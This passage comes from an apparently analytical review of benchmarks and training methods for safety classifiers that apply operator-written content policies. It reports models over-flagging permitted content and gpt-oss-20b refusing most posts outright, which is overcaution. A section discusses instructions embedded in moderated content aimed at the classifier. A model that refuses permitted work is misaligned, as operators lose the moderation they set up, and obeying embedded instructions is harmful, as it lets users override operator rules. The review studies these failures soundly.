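| Coding platform | Prejudice about gender or nationality, insults about appearance, hate | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.42 |

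Dong and colleagues attribute the poor results on esports chat to a conflict with safety training. The posts sound toxic, but the rules permit most insults. GPT-4.1's precision falls from 0.72 on shopping reviews to 0.51 on esports chat, so nearly half of the esports posts it flags are allowed.

But fewer posts break the esports rules, and this alone would lower both precision and F1. Consider a model that ignores the rules and flags exactly the 1,400 posts containing some kind of offence. If v of those posts break the rules in force, its precision is v/1400 and its recall is 1, so:

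F1 = 2v / (1400 + v)

Based on the benchmark's published counts, v is roughly 410 for esports chat and at most about 640 for the news livestream. These estimates are rough because one post can break several rules and the counts for some rare offences are missing. On esports chat, they imply a precision of about 0.29 and an F1 of about 0.45 for the rule-ignoring model. GPT-4.1's precision is well above that, at 0.51, and DeepSeek-v3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 also beat the F1, so these models were clearly using the permissions to some extent. GPT-4o mini may not have been, since its F1 of 0.44 is about the same as the rule-ignoring model's.

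For the news livestream, a model that ignored the rules and flagged everything offensive would score an F1 of up to 0.63. None of the six models with detailed results scores higher, so the performance that Dong and colleagues describe as robust may be no better than ignoring the rules. Differences in F1 between the four settings therefore don't show where safety training interferes most.

The benchmark contains more direct evidence of interference. One post claims that a man can't deal with people in person because he is a millennial. The rules permitted prejudice about age, but DeepSeek-R1 still flagged the post for it, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cited the permission and did not flag it. DeepSeek-v3.1 has an average precision of 0.44 over the four settings, so on average more than half of the posts it flags are allowed.

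Dong and colleagues also added two worked examples to the prompt, one of which shows a permitted insult. This raised average F1 by 0.03 across six models, but by less than 0.02 on esports chat. If the models had just failed to notice that insults were allowed, the example should have helped more on esports chat. The largest gain, 0.07, came on the coding platform, where a model has to distinguish forbidden prejudice from permitted insults. Some of the difficulty therefore seems to come from telling similar offences apart.

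Three language models, including DeepSeek-v3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, voted on the labels, and human experts decided only the cases where all three disagreed. These two models were then tested against those labels, so some of their mistakes may count as correct answers.

Safety training interfered most obviously with gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which Dong and colleagues left out of the main results. The smaller model gave no usable answer for about 94% of the posts in three of the four settings, and the larger one gave none for 38% to 46%. The smaller model also failed on 92% of posts in the first task, which has no unusual permissions, so the offensive content alone was probably enough to make it refuse. *GMP* doesn't include gpt-oss-safeguard, whose extra training may have removed the problem.

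### New structure

None of these five studies separately measures the effect of a new policy structure. Dong and colleagues use the same structure in all four settings, a list of prohibitions with everything else permitted. The image policies contain exceptions, such as the one for museum displays, but the study doesn't score them separately.

SafePyramid comes closest to testing how well transfer holds up as policies become less familiar. Its second level adds exceptions and conditions, and its third adds fictional concepts. When gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and GPT-5.5 judged one rule at a time, the exceptions and conditions changed their scores by only about four points, but the fictional concepts then lowered them by more than 30 points.

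Unfamiliar concepts therefore seem to lower scores more than exceptions do, at least when someone has already matched the exceptions to each rule. The drop is large partly because the scoring is all-or-nothing. With 29 rules at both levels and independent errors, gpt-oss-safeguard's scores correspond to a per-rule error rate that rises from about 3% to about 8%. The fictional cases may also be harder for people to judge, so even this comparison doesn't fully separate unfamiliarity from difficulty.

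The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of added structure either, because the second level has nearly twice as many rules as the first. In a better test, researchers would write the same set of rules on a familiar topic, such as harassment, first as a plain list and then with exceptions and an order of precedence. The number of rules and the correct verdicts would stay the same. Researchers could then repeat the test with an unfamiliar topic to see whether added structure reduces accuracy more when the topic is unfamiliar.

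### Separating distance from difficulty

A classifier may miss unfamiliar categories because they are far from its training data or because they are hard. To tell which, researchers need to vary the training while keeping the test the same. They could train two copies of one generic model on many policies, with equal amounts of data. Copy A would train on hate speech but never on financial impartiality, and copy B would do the opposite. Both would judge the same messages with the same definitions in the prompt.

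If both copies miss 57% of impartiality violations, then training on the category made no difference, so it must be difficult for this kind of model. If copy A misses 57% and copy B, which was trained on impartiality, misses only 15%, then copy A's lack of that training accounts for 42 points, and the remaining 15% is a rough measure of difficulty. Testing both copies on hate speech would show whether copy B has become better at everything.

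The experiment would need perhaps ten held-out categories rather than a single pair, because labelled examples may help with any category, near or far. Beforehand, people who don't know the results would rate how closely each definition resembles the ones in training. The test should also include harmless messages close to each category's boundary, so that a copy couldn't do well just by flagging more. If the gap between the copies grows as the held-out category becomes less similar, distance matters. If the gap stays about the same while the number of violations that both copies miss varies widely, difficulty explains most of the pattern in Liu and colleagues' results.

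## Whether the verdict follows the policy and nothing else

A classifier can catch violations of an unfamiliar policy just by recognising harm, as Llama Guard may have done with OpenAI's taxonomy. To test whether a classifier is actually following the policy, researchers use policy-flip pairs, or make a change that shouldn't affect the verdict and check whether it does.

The classifier's verdict must change when the rule that decides the case changes. If a financial firm deletes its rule against advice on buying shares, the classifier should stop flagging "Should I buy SPY today?" It must stay the same when the firm only reorders its rules or rewords them without altering their meaning, or when irrelevant text is added to the message.

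A classifier has to meet both requirements, because each is easy to meet alone. A classifier that ignores the policy will keep its verdict when the policy is reordered or reworded, but also when a rule changes. One that answers at random will often change its verdict when a rule changes, but just as often when nothing important has changed.

### Deleting the violated rule

In the May 2026 paper that introduced LPG, Li and colleagues also tested whether verdicts change when they should. They took conversations that violated a policy and deleted only the rules they broke, so that "safe" became the correct answer. The generic model Qwen3-4B switched to "safe" in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned in writing first. DynaGuard-8B, a model trained to apply user-written policies, switched in only 36%.

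Li and colleagues also tried deleting the whole policy. All three models then called almost everything safe, and their F1 fell below 6%. DynaGuard-8B therefore seems to need some list of rules before it flags much, but once it has one, it often flags the conversation even when the relevant rule is missing.

It is unclear whether these percentages cover all violations or only those that the model flagged at first, but the other results point to the latter. With the full policy, Qwen3-4B has an accuracy of 63% and an F1 of 26.9%, so it correctly flags about 7% of all the examples. The same calculation for DynaGuard-4B shows that violations make up at least 23% of the examples. Qwen3-4B therefore catches fewer than a third of the violations, so it can't have switched from "unsafe" to "safe" on 64% of them.

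If so, Qwen3-4B's result is based on about 35 conversations, since the test has roughly 500 examples. Those may also be the clearest violations, which are the easiest to link to a particular rule. The version that reasons first is a better comparison for DynaGuard-8B, because both correctly flag around a fifth of the examples. The gap between 82% and 36% is far too large to be due to chance.

Li and colleagues conclude that specialised training weakened the ability to reason about policies. However, they compared DynaGuard-8B with a generic model half its size, not with the model it was trained from, so the extent of any loss is unknown.

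### The Policy Shift Score

PolicyShiftBench, the image benchmark by Song and colleagues, has a score designed for cases where the verdict should change with the policy. Its 2,000 cases come from 265 images, each paired with seven or eight policy texts on average. For 262 of the images, those texts include at least one policy-flip pair.

To calculate the Policy Shift Score, Song and colleagues group the cases that share an image and a risk category. Within each group, they pair every policy that permits the image with every policy that blocks it. A pair counts as correct only if the model gets both verdicts right. The group's score is the share of correct pairs, and the final score is the average over all groups. Because every permissive policy is paired with every strict one, the group's score is a simple product:

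group score = (share of permissive policies judged correctly) × (share of strict policies judged correctly)

Take one image with two permissive and two strict policies:

| Model's errors | Permissive policies correct | Strict policies correct | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 |
| Blocks under one permissive policy | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0.5 |
| One error of each kind | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0.25 |
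| Blocks under every policy | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 |

A single error halves the score, although three of the four verdicts are still right. A model that blocks everything scores 0, but its F1 on a balanced set is 0.67, because its precision is 0.5 and its recall is 1.

Tossing a coin for each verdict would give an average score of about 0.25. A model that scores well below that is repeating its verdict on the same image under most policies rather than guessing.

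### Results on PolicyShiftBench

Song and colleagues trained their own classifier, PolicyShiftGuard. Half of the benchmark uses 16 policies from the same families as its training policies, and the other half uses 12 held-out policies. The table gives F1 and then the Policy Shift Score, both out of 100.

| Model | Training policy families | Held-out policies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B (generic) | 65.9 / 2.0 | 56.1 / 2.7 |
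| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (generic) | 29.0 / 9.5 | 12.1 / 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B (generic) | 61.7 / 32.1 | 37.1 / 22.6 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 29.2 / 2.0 | 9.9 / 1.1 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 63.6 / 4.2 | 54.7 / 2.2 |
| QwenGuard-7B | 39.0 / 10.2 | 39.5 / 9.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.5 / 25.7 | 27.0 / 11.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 / 42.7 | 57.8 / 48.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.0 / 45.4 | 74.2 / 55.9 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-3B | 85.6 / 79.0 | 47.8 / 50.5 |
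| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 86.8 / 73.8 | 67.0 / 70.4 |

Qwen2.5-VL-3B blocks nearly everything, with an F1 of 65.9 and a Policy Shift Score of 2.0. GuardReasoner-VL-3B, a specialised classifier, behaves similarly. On the training policy families, its F1 is higher than GPT-5.4's, but its Policy Shift Score is a tenth as high. An operator choosing between those two by F1 would pick GuardReasoner-VL-3B, which hardly responds to the policy.

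None of the six existing specialised classifiers in the test scores above 11. That fits the view that such classifiers keep applying the policy they were trained on, but it doesn't show that specialised training caused the problem, because small generic models also do poorly. The generic Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores 9.5 and 0.0, and QwenGuard-7B changes its verdicts correctly at least as often.

PolicyShiftGuard, whose training included policy-flip pairs, is the best evidence that a small classifier can learn to change its verdict with the policy. The 7B version scores almost as well on the held-out policies as on the training families, though the 3B version drops from 79.0 to 50.5. The held-out policies stay within familiar risk categories, so these results only show transfer to similar policies.

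The held-out scores also come from fewer cases than the benchmark's size suggests. Nearly all the scores are multiples of 1/186, which points to about 93 groups, most with only one or two pairs. With so few groups, PolicyShiftGuard-7B's score of 70.4 has a margin of error of roughly nine points. The model probably does outperform Gemini 3 Flash, but how much better it is remains uncertain.

### One text under three criteria

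A policy can also change what kind of evidence makes content a violation. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, asked four general-purpose models to judge the same texts separately under three criteria:

- Appearance: the text contains offensive language that is severe, repeated or dominant. Mild, joking or quoted words don't count.
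- Intention: the author supports or encourages harm. Criticism and neutral reporting don't count.
- Demonstration: the text itself contains methods, steps or details that someone could imitate. Asking for them doesn't count.

Asking how to kill someone and get away with it violates the intention criterion but not the demonstration criterion, because the question contains no method. Llama-3.1-70B flagged the question under both criteria. It also flagged a question as a demonstration when a user asked which piracy websites to avoid, although the question explains nothing about piracy.

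The existing datasets had no separate labels for these criteria, so Zhang, Peng and Loftin derived them. GPT-4.1 scored each text from 0 to 10 on six features without seeing the criteria, and fixed formulas turned the scores into labels. For intention, the formula was:

unsafe = (harmful theme > 3) and (endorsement > 3) and (endorsement − neutrality > 2)

They then split the texts by whether two criteria give the same label. A model gets a text right only if both of its verdicts are correct. The table compares intention with demonstration. Each cell gives the share of texts the model got right, first when the labels were the same and then when they differed.

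| Model | Civil Comments | X-Sensitive | OpenAI's 2022 set | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.99 / 0.25 | 0.98 / 0.34 | 0.91 / 0.47 | 0.24 / 0.07 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.99 / 0.29 | 0.98 / 0.39 | 0.85 / 0.53 | 0.59 / 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 / 0.28 | 0.94 / 0.22 | 0.83 / 0.38 | 0.43 / 0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.74 / 0.31 | 0.65 / 0.29 | 0.71 / 0.24 | 0.56 / 0.15 |

In all 16 comparisons, the models did worse when the two criteria required different verdicts. The scores of 0.99 on Civil Comments, a collection of online comments, are less impressive than they look because nearly all of those texts are safe under both criteria, so a model can be right by answering "safe" twice. GPT-5.2 has an accuracy of 0.91 on Civil Comments under the intention criterion but catches only a third of the violations.

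Comparing appearance with intention shows the opposite problem, because the models changed their verdicts in many cases where they should have kept them the same. They tended to flag mild or joking language under the appearance criterion, which excludes such language. On Civil Comments, Gemini got 72% of the texts right when the two labels differed, but only 39% when they were the same.

The exact figures may be unreliable because the published tables conflict in places. On X-Sensitive, a set of social-media posts, Gemini's results imply that the intention and demonstration criteria give the same label to at least 89% of the texts. Llama's scores in the table above would then mean it labelled at least 86% of all texts correctly under the intention criterion, but its listed accuracy is 75%. The study also includes no specialised classifiers, so it shows that generic models follow policies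 imperfectly, but not whether safety training makes them better or worse at it.

### Reordering the rules

Li and colleagues tested whether verdicts stay the same when the rules are reordered. They used 2,000 examples from GuardSet-X, each decided by a single rule, and presented the rules in their original order, in reverse and in random order.

| Model | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, reordered | Same verdict |
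|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 75.60% | 72.83% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning first | 77.25% | 77.68% | 89.1% |
| GuardReasoner-3B | 60.70% | 67.07% | 65.7% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 81.65% | 74.23% | 86.7% |

Accuracy alone is a poor measure of stability, because changes from right to wrong can be offset by changes from wrong to right. DynaGuard-8B lost the most accuracy, but its verdict changed on about 13% of the examples, compared with 20% for Qwen3-4B. For accuracy to fall by more than seven points, at least three-quarters of DynaGuard-8B's changes must have been from right to wrong, while Qwen3-4B's errors and corrections nearly cancelled out. GuardReasoner-3B became more accurate even though a third of its verdicts changed.

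Li and colleagues also cite the large standard deviations of the consistency figures, from 31 to 47 points, as a sign that verdicts change arbitrarily. But each example is either consistent or not, so the standard deviation depends only on the average consistency p and equals √(p(1 − p)). At 80% consistency it is 40 points, whatever causes the verdicts to change.

Li and colleagues modified DynaBench by shuffling the rules in half of the examples. In 30% of the violations, they also removed the violated rules and changed the label to "safe". DynaGuard-4B's accuracy fell from 71.8% on the original test to 59.5% on the modified one. The deletions could explain at most about ten of those twelve points, even if the model had kept every verdict the same after them, so the shuffling probably caused some of the drop. LPG, which was trained on constantly changing lists of rules, lost less than two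 points. Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 56.9% to 63.1%, most likely because it usually answers "safe" and the deletions made that answer correct more often.

### Rewording the instructions

Rewording the instructions can have a larger effect than reordering them. In *Reliable to Expressive*, Lim, Choi and Kim (2026) tested classifiers on 520 labelled exchanges about finance under three sets of instructions. Under one set, the classifier judges whether the reply carries out a specific harmful behaviour; under another, whether it violates a stated policy; and under the third, whether it helps someone achieve a malicious goal in a regulated field. The labels are the same for all three sets, so a stable classifier should be about equally accurate with each.

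| Model | Harmful behaviour | Policy violation | Malicious goal | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (generic) | 77.50 | 67.31 | 81.92 | 14.61 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 75.00 | 59.62 | 84.23 | 24.61 |
| gpt-oss-20b (generic) | 90.96 | 92.23 | 92.31 | 1.35 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 92.69 | 92.23 | 94.62 | 2.39 |

Llama Guard 3 was much less stable than the generic model it is based on. Its accuracy and recall imply that it flagged roughly three-quarters of the safe replies when asked about policy violations, but less than a quarter when asked about harmful behaviour. Both gpt-oss models were stable. The one-point difference between their ranges amounts to about five replies, which is too few to show whether OpenAI's extra training had any effect.

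The three sets of instructions aren't exact paraphrases. A reply could break a policy without helping anyone achieve a malicious goal, and a careful reader might then give two different verdicts, so some of the changes included in the range may be justified. A model that ignored the instructions completely would have a range of zero, so the stability of gpt-oss-safeguard is good only if its verdicts also change when a rule does. Lim and colleagues didn't test this.

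### Adding irrelevant documents

Many chatbots search for documents related to the user's question and add them to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A classifier that checks the prompt may then receive several pages of harmless text along with the question. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) measured how often this changes the verdict. They used three versions of Llama Guard and the two generic gpt-oss models to classify 6,795 harmful requests, first alone and then with five related passages from Wikipedia.

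On average, 10.9% of the verdicts changed, and 72% of those changes went from right to wrong. The rate for individual models ranged from 3% to 24%, with Llama Guard 4 the highest. The models ran at a temperature of 0, which minimises randomness in their output, so the changes are unlikely to be chance variation between runs.

The classifiers also judged 54,179 replies that eight chatbots had written to these requests. Adding the passages changed 8.4% of the verdicts on average. gpt-oss-20b was the least stable model, with about 15% of its verdicts changing, although it had been one of the most stable on requests. When She and colleagues checked 150 of the changed verdicts by hand, 64% had gone from right to wrong.

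The requests were all harmful, and most of the verdicts that changed went from "unsafe" to "safe", which was wrong. The researchers then tried 1,569 harmless requests that classifiers often mistake for harmful ones. About 14% of those verdicts changed, two-thirds of them to "safe", which this time was correct. Encyclopaedia text apparently makes whatever comes with it look more innocent.

Length doesn't seem to be the main cause, because one passage had nearly as much effect as ten for most models. Relevance mattered somewhat. When judging replies, four of the five models changed fewer verdicts with random passages than with relevant ones, by 1.4 to 2.6 percentage points. When judging requests, some models changed fewer verdicts with random passages and others changed more.

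Neither remedy solved the problem. More reasoning reduced gpt-oss-120b's rate of changed verdicts by only 0.5 points on requests and 1.5 on replies. Telling the models to ignore the documents made three of the five more stable on requests and all five more stable on replies. But for four of the five models, a larger share of the remaining changes on requests were harmful.

These tests cover familiar harms under an unchanged policy. An operator with a new policy would face this instability on top of any difficulty in applying the rules.

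### When the content contains instructions

Some irrelevant text is worse than a distraction because it contains instructions for the classifier. Only the operator should be able to set the rules, so the classifier should judge any instructions in a user's message as part of the message and not obey them. *AdaGuard* (2026), which presents classifiers for the behaviour of AI agents, puts the policy in the trusted system instruction and the record of what the agent did in a marked section for untrusted text.

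OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard to follow a similar order of authority, with system instructions first, then the developer's, then the user's. It then tested what the models did when these instructions conflicted. The 20-billion-parameter version did worse than the generic gpt-oss-20b on all six tests, and the 120-billion-parameter version did worse than its generic counterpart on four of the six. The smaller model had the largest drop, 22 points. The larger model improved by 16 points on one test. OpenAI says more research is needed to understand why its specialised models tend to do worse.

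OpenAI ran these tests in a chat setting, not on policy classification, and it doesn't recommend using gpt-oss-safeguard as a chatbot. A model that confuses instructions in a conversation may still keep the policy and the content separate when its only task is to classify. The results don't show that gpt-oss-safeguard fails to do this, but they are a reason to test it directly.

### Are the edited policies fair tests?

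The deletion test probably counts some correct verdicts as errors, because the content may still break one of the remaining rules. DynaBench policies have 13.8 rules on average and as many as 91, so some rules are likely to overlap. If a policy forbids both insults and unprofessional language, a model should still flag an insult after the rule on insults is deleted. But overlap would lower every model's result, and Qwen3-4B still switched its verdict in 82% of its cases when it reasoned first. Overlap probably explains part of DynaGuard-8B's 36%, but not most of its gap with Qwen3-4B.

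Edited policies can also stop making sense. In one 32-rule policy from SafePyramid, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, the first rule changes what Rule 5 requires when a user claims that someone in authority approved the request. If a researcher deletes Rule 5, the first rule refers to a rule that no longer exists. If the researcher shuffles and renumbers the rules without updating the reference, it points to the wrong rule. Simply deleting or shuffling rules is a fair test only when no rule depends on another.

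The order of a policy's rules can also carry meaning, for instance when an operator intends the first matching rule to take precedence. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) therefore states that order implies no priority, and checks every rewrite. Three annotators must agree that the new text preserves six things: the strength of each obligation, its scope, its exceptions, the burden of proof, the default verdict and the level of risk tolerated. A rewrite can pass if it uses synonyms, switches between active and passive voice, or moves an exception within the same block of rules. Changing "unsafe unless" to "safe unless" fails the check because it may justifiably change the verdict in borderline cases. Some of the instructions that Lim and colleagues used might not pass this check.

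Automatic labels are another weak point. For PolicyShiftBench, three models described each image, and fixed rules turned the descriptions into verdicts. The descriptions agreed on 97.5% of details, but the models may share mistakes. In a blind check, people matched 88% of the labels for the training policy families and 90% for the held-out policies. If their errors were independent, they would match both labels in a pair about 77% of the time on the training families. PolicyShiftGuard-3B scores 79.0 there, so it may have learned some patterns in the benchmark's labels as well as how to apply its policies.

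Label errors matter even more for the study of three criteria. Zhang, Peng and Loftin had five people label 200 texts, and the majority agreed with the automatic labels 82% of the time on appearance, 84% on intention and 98% on demonstration. But on Civil Comments, the intention and demonstration labels differ for at most about 11% of the texts. If 16% of the intention labels there were wrong, errors alone could produce many of these apparent differences. The 200 texts deliberately included extra ones where the two labels differ, which is reassuring, but there is no separate agreement figure for them. The results on OpenAI's 2022 set have the same weakness, since the two criteria rarely differ there either.

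A model may refuse to apply a policy that it understands. Zhang, Peng and Loftin argue that a model should never apply a criterion that promotes harm, but should be able to apply an adult site's rules permitting legal sexual content. Tests therefore need policies that a legitimate service might use.

### What a convincing test would include

A convincing test would start from policies that operators actually use, with people who write policies making the edits. Each message would appear under several versions of its policy:

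- the original;
- a version with a change to the rule that decides the case;
- a version without some other rule that has no bearing on the message;
- a reordered or reworded version that independent readers have certified as equivalent.

Deleting an unrelated rule is a useful control because it also shortens the policy. If a model switches to "safe" as often after that deletion as it does after losing the rule the content violates, it is reacting to the policy's length or to the edit itself, not to which rule is missing.

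Li and colleagues' changes only turned violations into permitted content, which favours models that lean towards "safe". A fair test would also add rules that forbid something the original policy allowed, such as a ban on discussing share prices. People who don't know the intended verdict should label every version, and the researchers should drop the cases on which the labellers disagree.

The classifier should also name the rule behind each "unsafe" verdict. If it still flags a message after the deletion, researchers can check whether the rule it cites applies. If the rule applies, the edit was faulty. If the rule has nothing to do with the message, the classifier flagged the content without basing its verdict on the policy.

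An evaluation should count a message as correct only if the model is right under every version of the policy, and it should report how often the verdict changes when it shouldn't alongside how often it changes when it should. The LPG probes allow a rough comparison of these two rates, although they used different datasets. DynaGuard-8B changed its verdict in 36% of cases when the violated rule was removed and in 13% when only the order of the rules changed. For Qwen3-4B, the figures were 64% and 20% without reasoning, and 82% and 11% when it reasoned first.

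## Which training methods improve transfer to unseen policies

DynaGuard-8B often keeps flagging a conversation after someone deletes the rule it violated, and ordinary fine-tuning left two generic models almost unable to name financial violations. Such failures may be an unavoidable result of specialising a model, or they may come from the training data, in which case developers can fix them by changing the data. Several groups have tried this since 2023. Their results suggest that better data help, but it is hard to say how much because most groups tested their models on their own benchmarks.

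### Changing the policy but not the message

A model trained under a single fixed policy can learn to classify content without using the policy's text. The remedy is to train it on the same content under several policies that require different verdicts.

One message in NVIDIA's Aegis dataset reads "List of perverse words to call someone." Its label is "safe" because the dataset's harassment rules don't mention lists of insults. The table shows how the correct label depends on the policy.

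| Policy in the prompt | Correct label |
|---|---|
| The original 12 categories | Safe |
| The original policy without the weapons and threat categories | Safe |
| The original policy, with a new clause under harassment that forbids lists of insults | Unsafe |
| The edited policy without the harassment category | Safe |

Liu and colleagues use the first and third versions in their paper. The other two illustrate deletion on the same message. A classifier that ignores the policy gives the same answer all four times, so it must get at least one wrong.

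The second version is as important as the third. Without examples like it, where the policy changes but the verdict doesn't, a model could learn that any altered policy means "unsafe".

### Dropped categories in Llama Guard

Inan and colleagues trained Llama Guard in 2023 with the kinds of deletion shown in the table's second and fourth rows. They never edited a definition, so the model only had to learn which of its six categories were active.

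Llama Guard's results show that it learned to use the category list in its prompt. To test each category, the prompt listed only that category, and messages that violated only the other five counted as safe. Of the dataset's 6,769 unsafe prompts, 89 concern suicide or self-harm. A classifier that recognised harm but ignored the category list would rank those 89 no higher than other unsafe prompts, giving an AUPRC of about 0.01. Llama Guard reached 0.842. On guns and illegal weapons it reached 0.798, compared with about 0.02 for a classifier that ignored the list.

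These scores use the definitions Llama Guard was trained on, so they don't measure whether it would respond to a changed definition. They also cover only the model trained with the deletions, so the effect of the deletions is unknown.

### Augmented Policy Training

Liu and colleagues added edited definitions. Their method, Augmented Policy Training (APT), makes one altered copy of each of the 24,096 Aegis training prompts, about half of which are unsafe:

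1. For each of the 12,206 unsafe prompts, a program deletes between one and five categories at random. It always keeps at least one that the prompt violates, so the label stays "unsafe". It then renumbers the remaining categories. A question about injecting drugs violates category S5 in the original policy, but S3 once two earlier categories are gone.
2. For each safe prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet looks for a change in the policy that would make the prompt a violation. It can edit an existing category, as with the list of insults, and it did this for 2,964 prompts. If no category fits, it writes a new one. For a question about whether humans may eat any animal, it wrote a category on the ethical treatment of animals. It added new categories for 4,788 prompts.
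3. The remaining 4,138 safe prompts have no such edit. The program deletes random categories from their policies and keeps the label "safe".
4. The altered copies join the originals, and the model trains on all 48,192 examples in the usual way.

The instructions to Claude required rules that would apply to more than the one message. About 30% of the new categories concern manipulation, about 10% concern deception, and about 10% concern unauthorised role-playing. The rest include academic dishonesty, animal welfare and labour exploitation.

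All the changed labels go from "safe" to "unsafe". Liu and colleagues considered the opposite change too error-prone to automate, because a harmful message may break several rules at once. As a result, the training data never include a harmful message that the policy permits, such as the password-cracking advice on the cybersecurity platform. In contrast, the changed labels in Llama Guard's training all went from "unsafe" to "safe", and no policy forbade anything new. Combining the two methods would be an obvious next step.

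Liu and colleagues compared APT with ordinary fine-tuning on the unaltered Aegis prompts. The table lists scores for the model before training, after ordinary fine-tuning, and after APT, in that order.

| Test | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis, F1 | 0.72 / 0.87 / 0.87 | 0.82 / 0.87 / 0.87 |
| FinancialRisk, F1 | 0.54 / 0.71 / 0.83 | 0.81 / 0.75 / 0.80 |
| FinancialRisk, category F1 | 0.19 / 0.02 / 0.39 | 0.19 / 0.01 / 0.34 |
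| Do-Not-Answer, recall | 0.95 / 0.62 / 0.78 | 0.74 / 0.64 / 0.57 |
| Do-Not-Answer, category F1 | 0.19 / 0.15 / 0.31 | 0.45 / 0.15 / 0.35 |

Both kinds of training use the same prompts and models, but APT does better on the financial policy and no worse on Aegis. This is the clearest evidence that the training data cause at least part of the problem.

APT helped Llama detect violations of financial impartiality, the rule against advice on what to buy or sell, even though Aegis has no similar category. Llama missed 92% of these violations after ordinary fine-tuning. After APT it missed 45% and raised 43 false alarms under that category. The much larger generic Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct missed 39% but raised 142 false alarms.

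Gemma's results are less impressive. On FinancialRisk, APT repaired most of the damage from ordinary fine-tuning, but the untrained model was already as good. Compared with the untrained model, APT raised recall from 0.72 to 0.81 but lowered precision from 0.93 to 0.80. With roughly 900 violations in the test, the APT model caught about 80 more of them and raised about 130 more false alarms. On Do-Not-Answer, Gemma caught fewer violations after APT than after ordinary fine-tuning. An operator who already has a capable generic model can't count on APT to make it better at detecting violations of new policies.

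Liu and colleagues stress that their one-billion-parameter model matches or beats classifiers eight times its size. This holds for yes-or-no verdicts on FinancialRisk, where the model scores 0.83, the same as Granite Guardian and above Llama-Guard-3-8B's 0.65. But it is much worse at naming the violated category, with an F1 of 0.39, compared with 0.53 for Llama Guard and 0.62 for ShieldGemma-9B.

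FinancialRisk was also not entirely new to the project. The researchers used 800 other messages from the same dataset to guide the development of their models. They also told Claude to consider financial services, among other areas, when inventing rules, so a few of the training rules may resemble those in the test. Both facts could have increased the 12-point gain over ordinary fine-tuning, though neither accounts for all of it.

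Two further tests don't have this problem, but they are hard to interpret because they contain only unsafe prompts. On the medical requests of MedSafetyBench, Llama with APT flagged 99%, compared with 95% before any training. It rarely named the right category (an F1 of 0.14), so it may have been flagging almost everything. On AIR-BENCH 2024, a set of 4,395 prompts based on government regulations and company policies, it flagged 77%, compared with 60% after ordinary fine-tuning and 90% before any training.

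### What deletion and editing each contribute

Liu and colleagues also trained Llama with each change separately. These are the results on FinancialRisk:

| Training data | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis, unaltered | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| With shuffled categories | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| With deletion | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| With editing | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| With deletion and editing | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
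| With deletion, editing and shuffling | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.83 |

With editing alone, the model caught every violation but also flagged one harmless message for each violation it caught. Liu and colleagues write that it called every message unsafe, which can't be quite right. Violations make up at most 39% of the messages, so if the model had flagged everything, at most 39% of the flagged messages would have been violations, not half. Still, the model had clearly become far too strict.

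A new shortcut probably explains this result. Every training example with an edited policy was labeled "unsafe", while examples with the original policy had both labels. The model could therefore do well in training by detecting an unusual policy, without interpreting the new clause. The FinancialRisk policy is very different from the policy in Aegis, so a model trained on Aegis could apply the same shortcut to it.

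Adding deletion weakens this shortcut by supplying altered policies with safe messages, but these make up only 4,138 of the 24,096 altered examples (about one in six). The model could also tell the two kinds of alteration apart by length, since policies have 12 or 13 categories after editing and 7 to 11 after deletion. The financial policy has eight, so its length may partly explain why the model was less likely to label messages unsafe under it. Adding edits that don't affect the message's label would remove this clue and teach the model to ignore irrelevant changes.

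Deletion alone accounts for about half of the total gain in F1, although in APT it never changes whether a message is safe or unsafe. Some of the benefit therefore comes just from varying the policy's length and numbering. Renumbering probably also explains much of the recovery in naming categories, since the model can no longer memorise what S3 means. The separate results cover only yes-or-no verdicts, so they can't confirm this.

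### Neighbouring questions in Shieldstral

Shieldstral, a three-billion-parameter model that Mistral presented in July 2026, answers yes-or-no questions. This format let Calvi and colleagues combine public datasets with incompatible categories, because any label can become the answer to a question. It also means that an operator has to ask a separate question for each rule.

The developers' training data contain about 54 million examples: 45.2 million texts from public datasets, 4.5 million examples that include images, and 4.4 million for which a language model generated material. Given a harmless text, a target category and a neighbouring category, the language model rewrites the text to violate the target category but not the neighbouring one, then writes a question about each category. In one example, the rewritten text advises someone to wait until people are asleep and set the place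 on fire. The right answer is "yes" to a question about encouraging physical violence and "no" to the question about the neighbouring category.

Each text in the dataset appears with both "yes" and "no" answers, and so does each kind of question. The model therefore can't predict the label from the text or the question alone, which avoids the shortcut that edited policies created in APT. More categories are wrong than right for any given text, so Calvi and colleagues added reworded copies of the "yes" examples to keep the model from learning to favor "no". They also varied the wording of the questions and instructions.

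To test the result, they designed a separate taxonomy with 52 narrow categories in 26 groups and 12 top-level classes. Each category has one fixed question. A language model turns a harmless text into two harmful ones. The first violates the category, and the second violates only a neighbouring category. For a question about physical violence, the second text might describe a kidnapping. Another language model checks the labels. The final test set uses different language models and source texts from the training data. To compare training methods, they used a validation set made with the same language models as the training data. The table gives validation results in per cent.

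| Training | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 37.8 |
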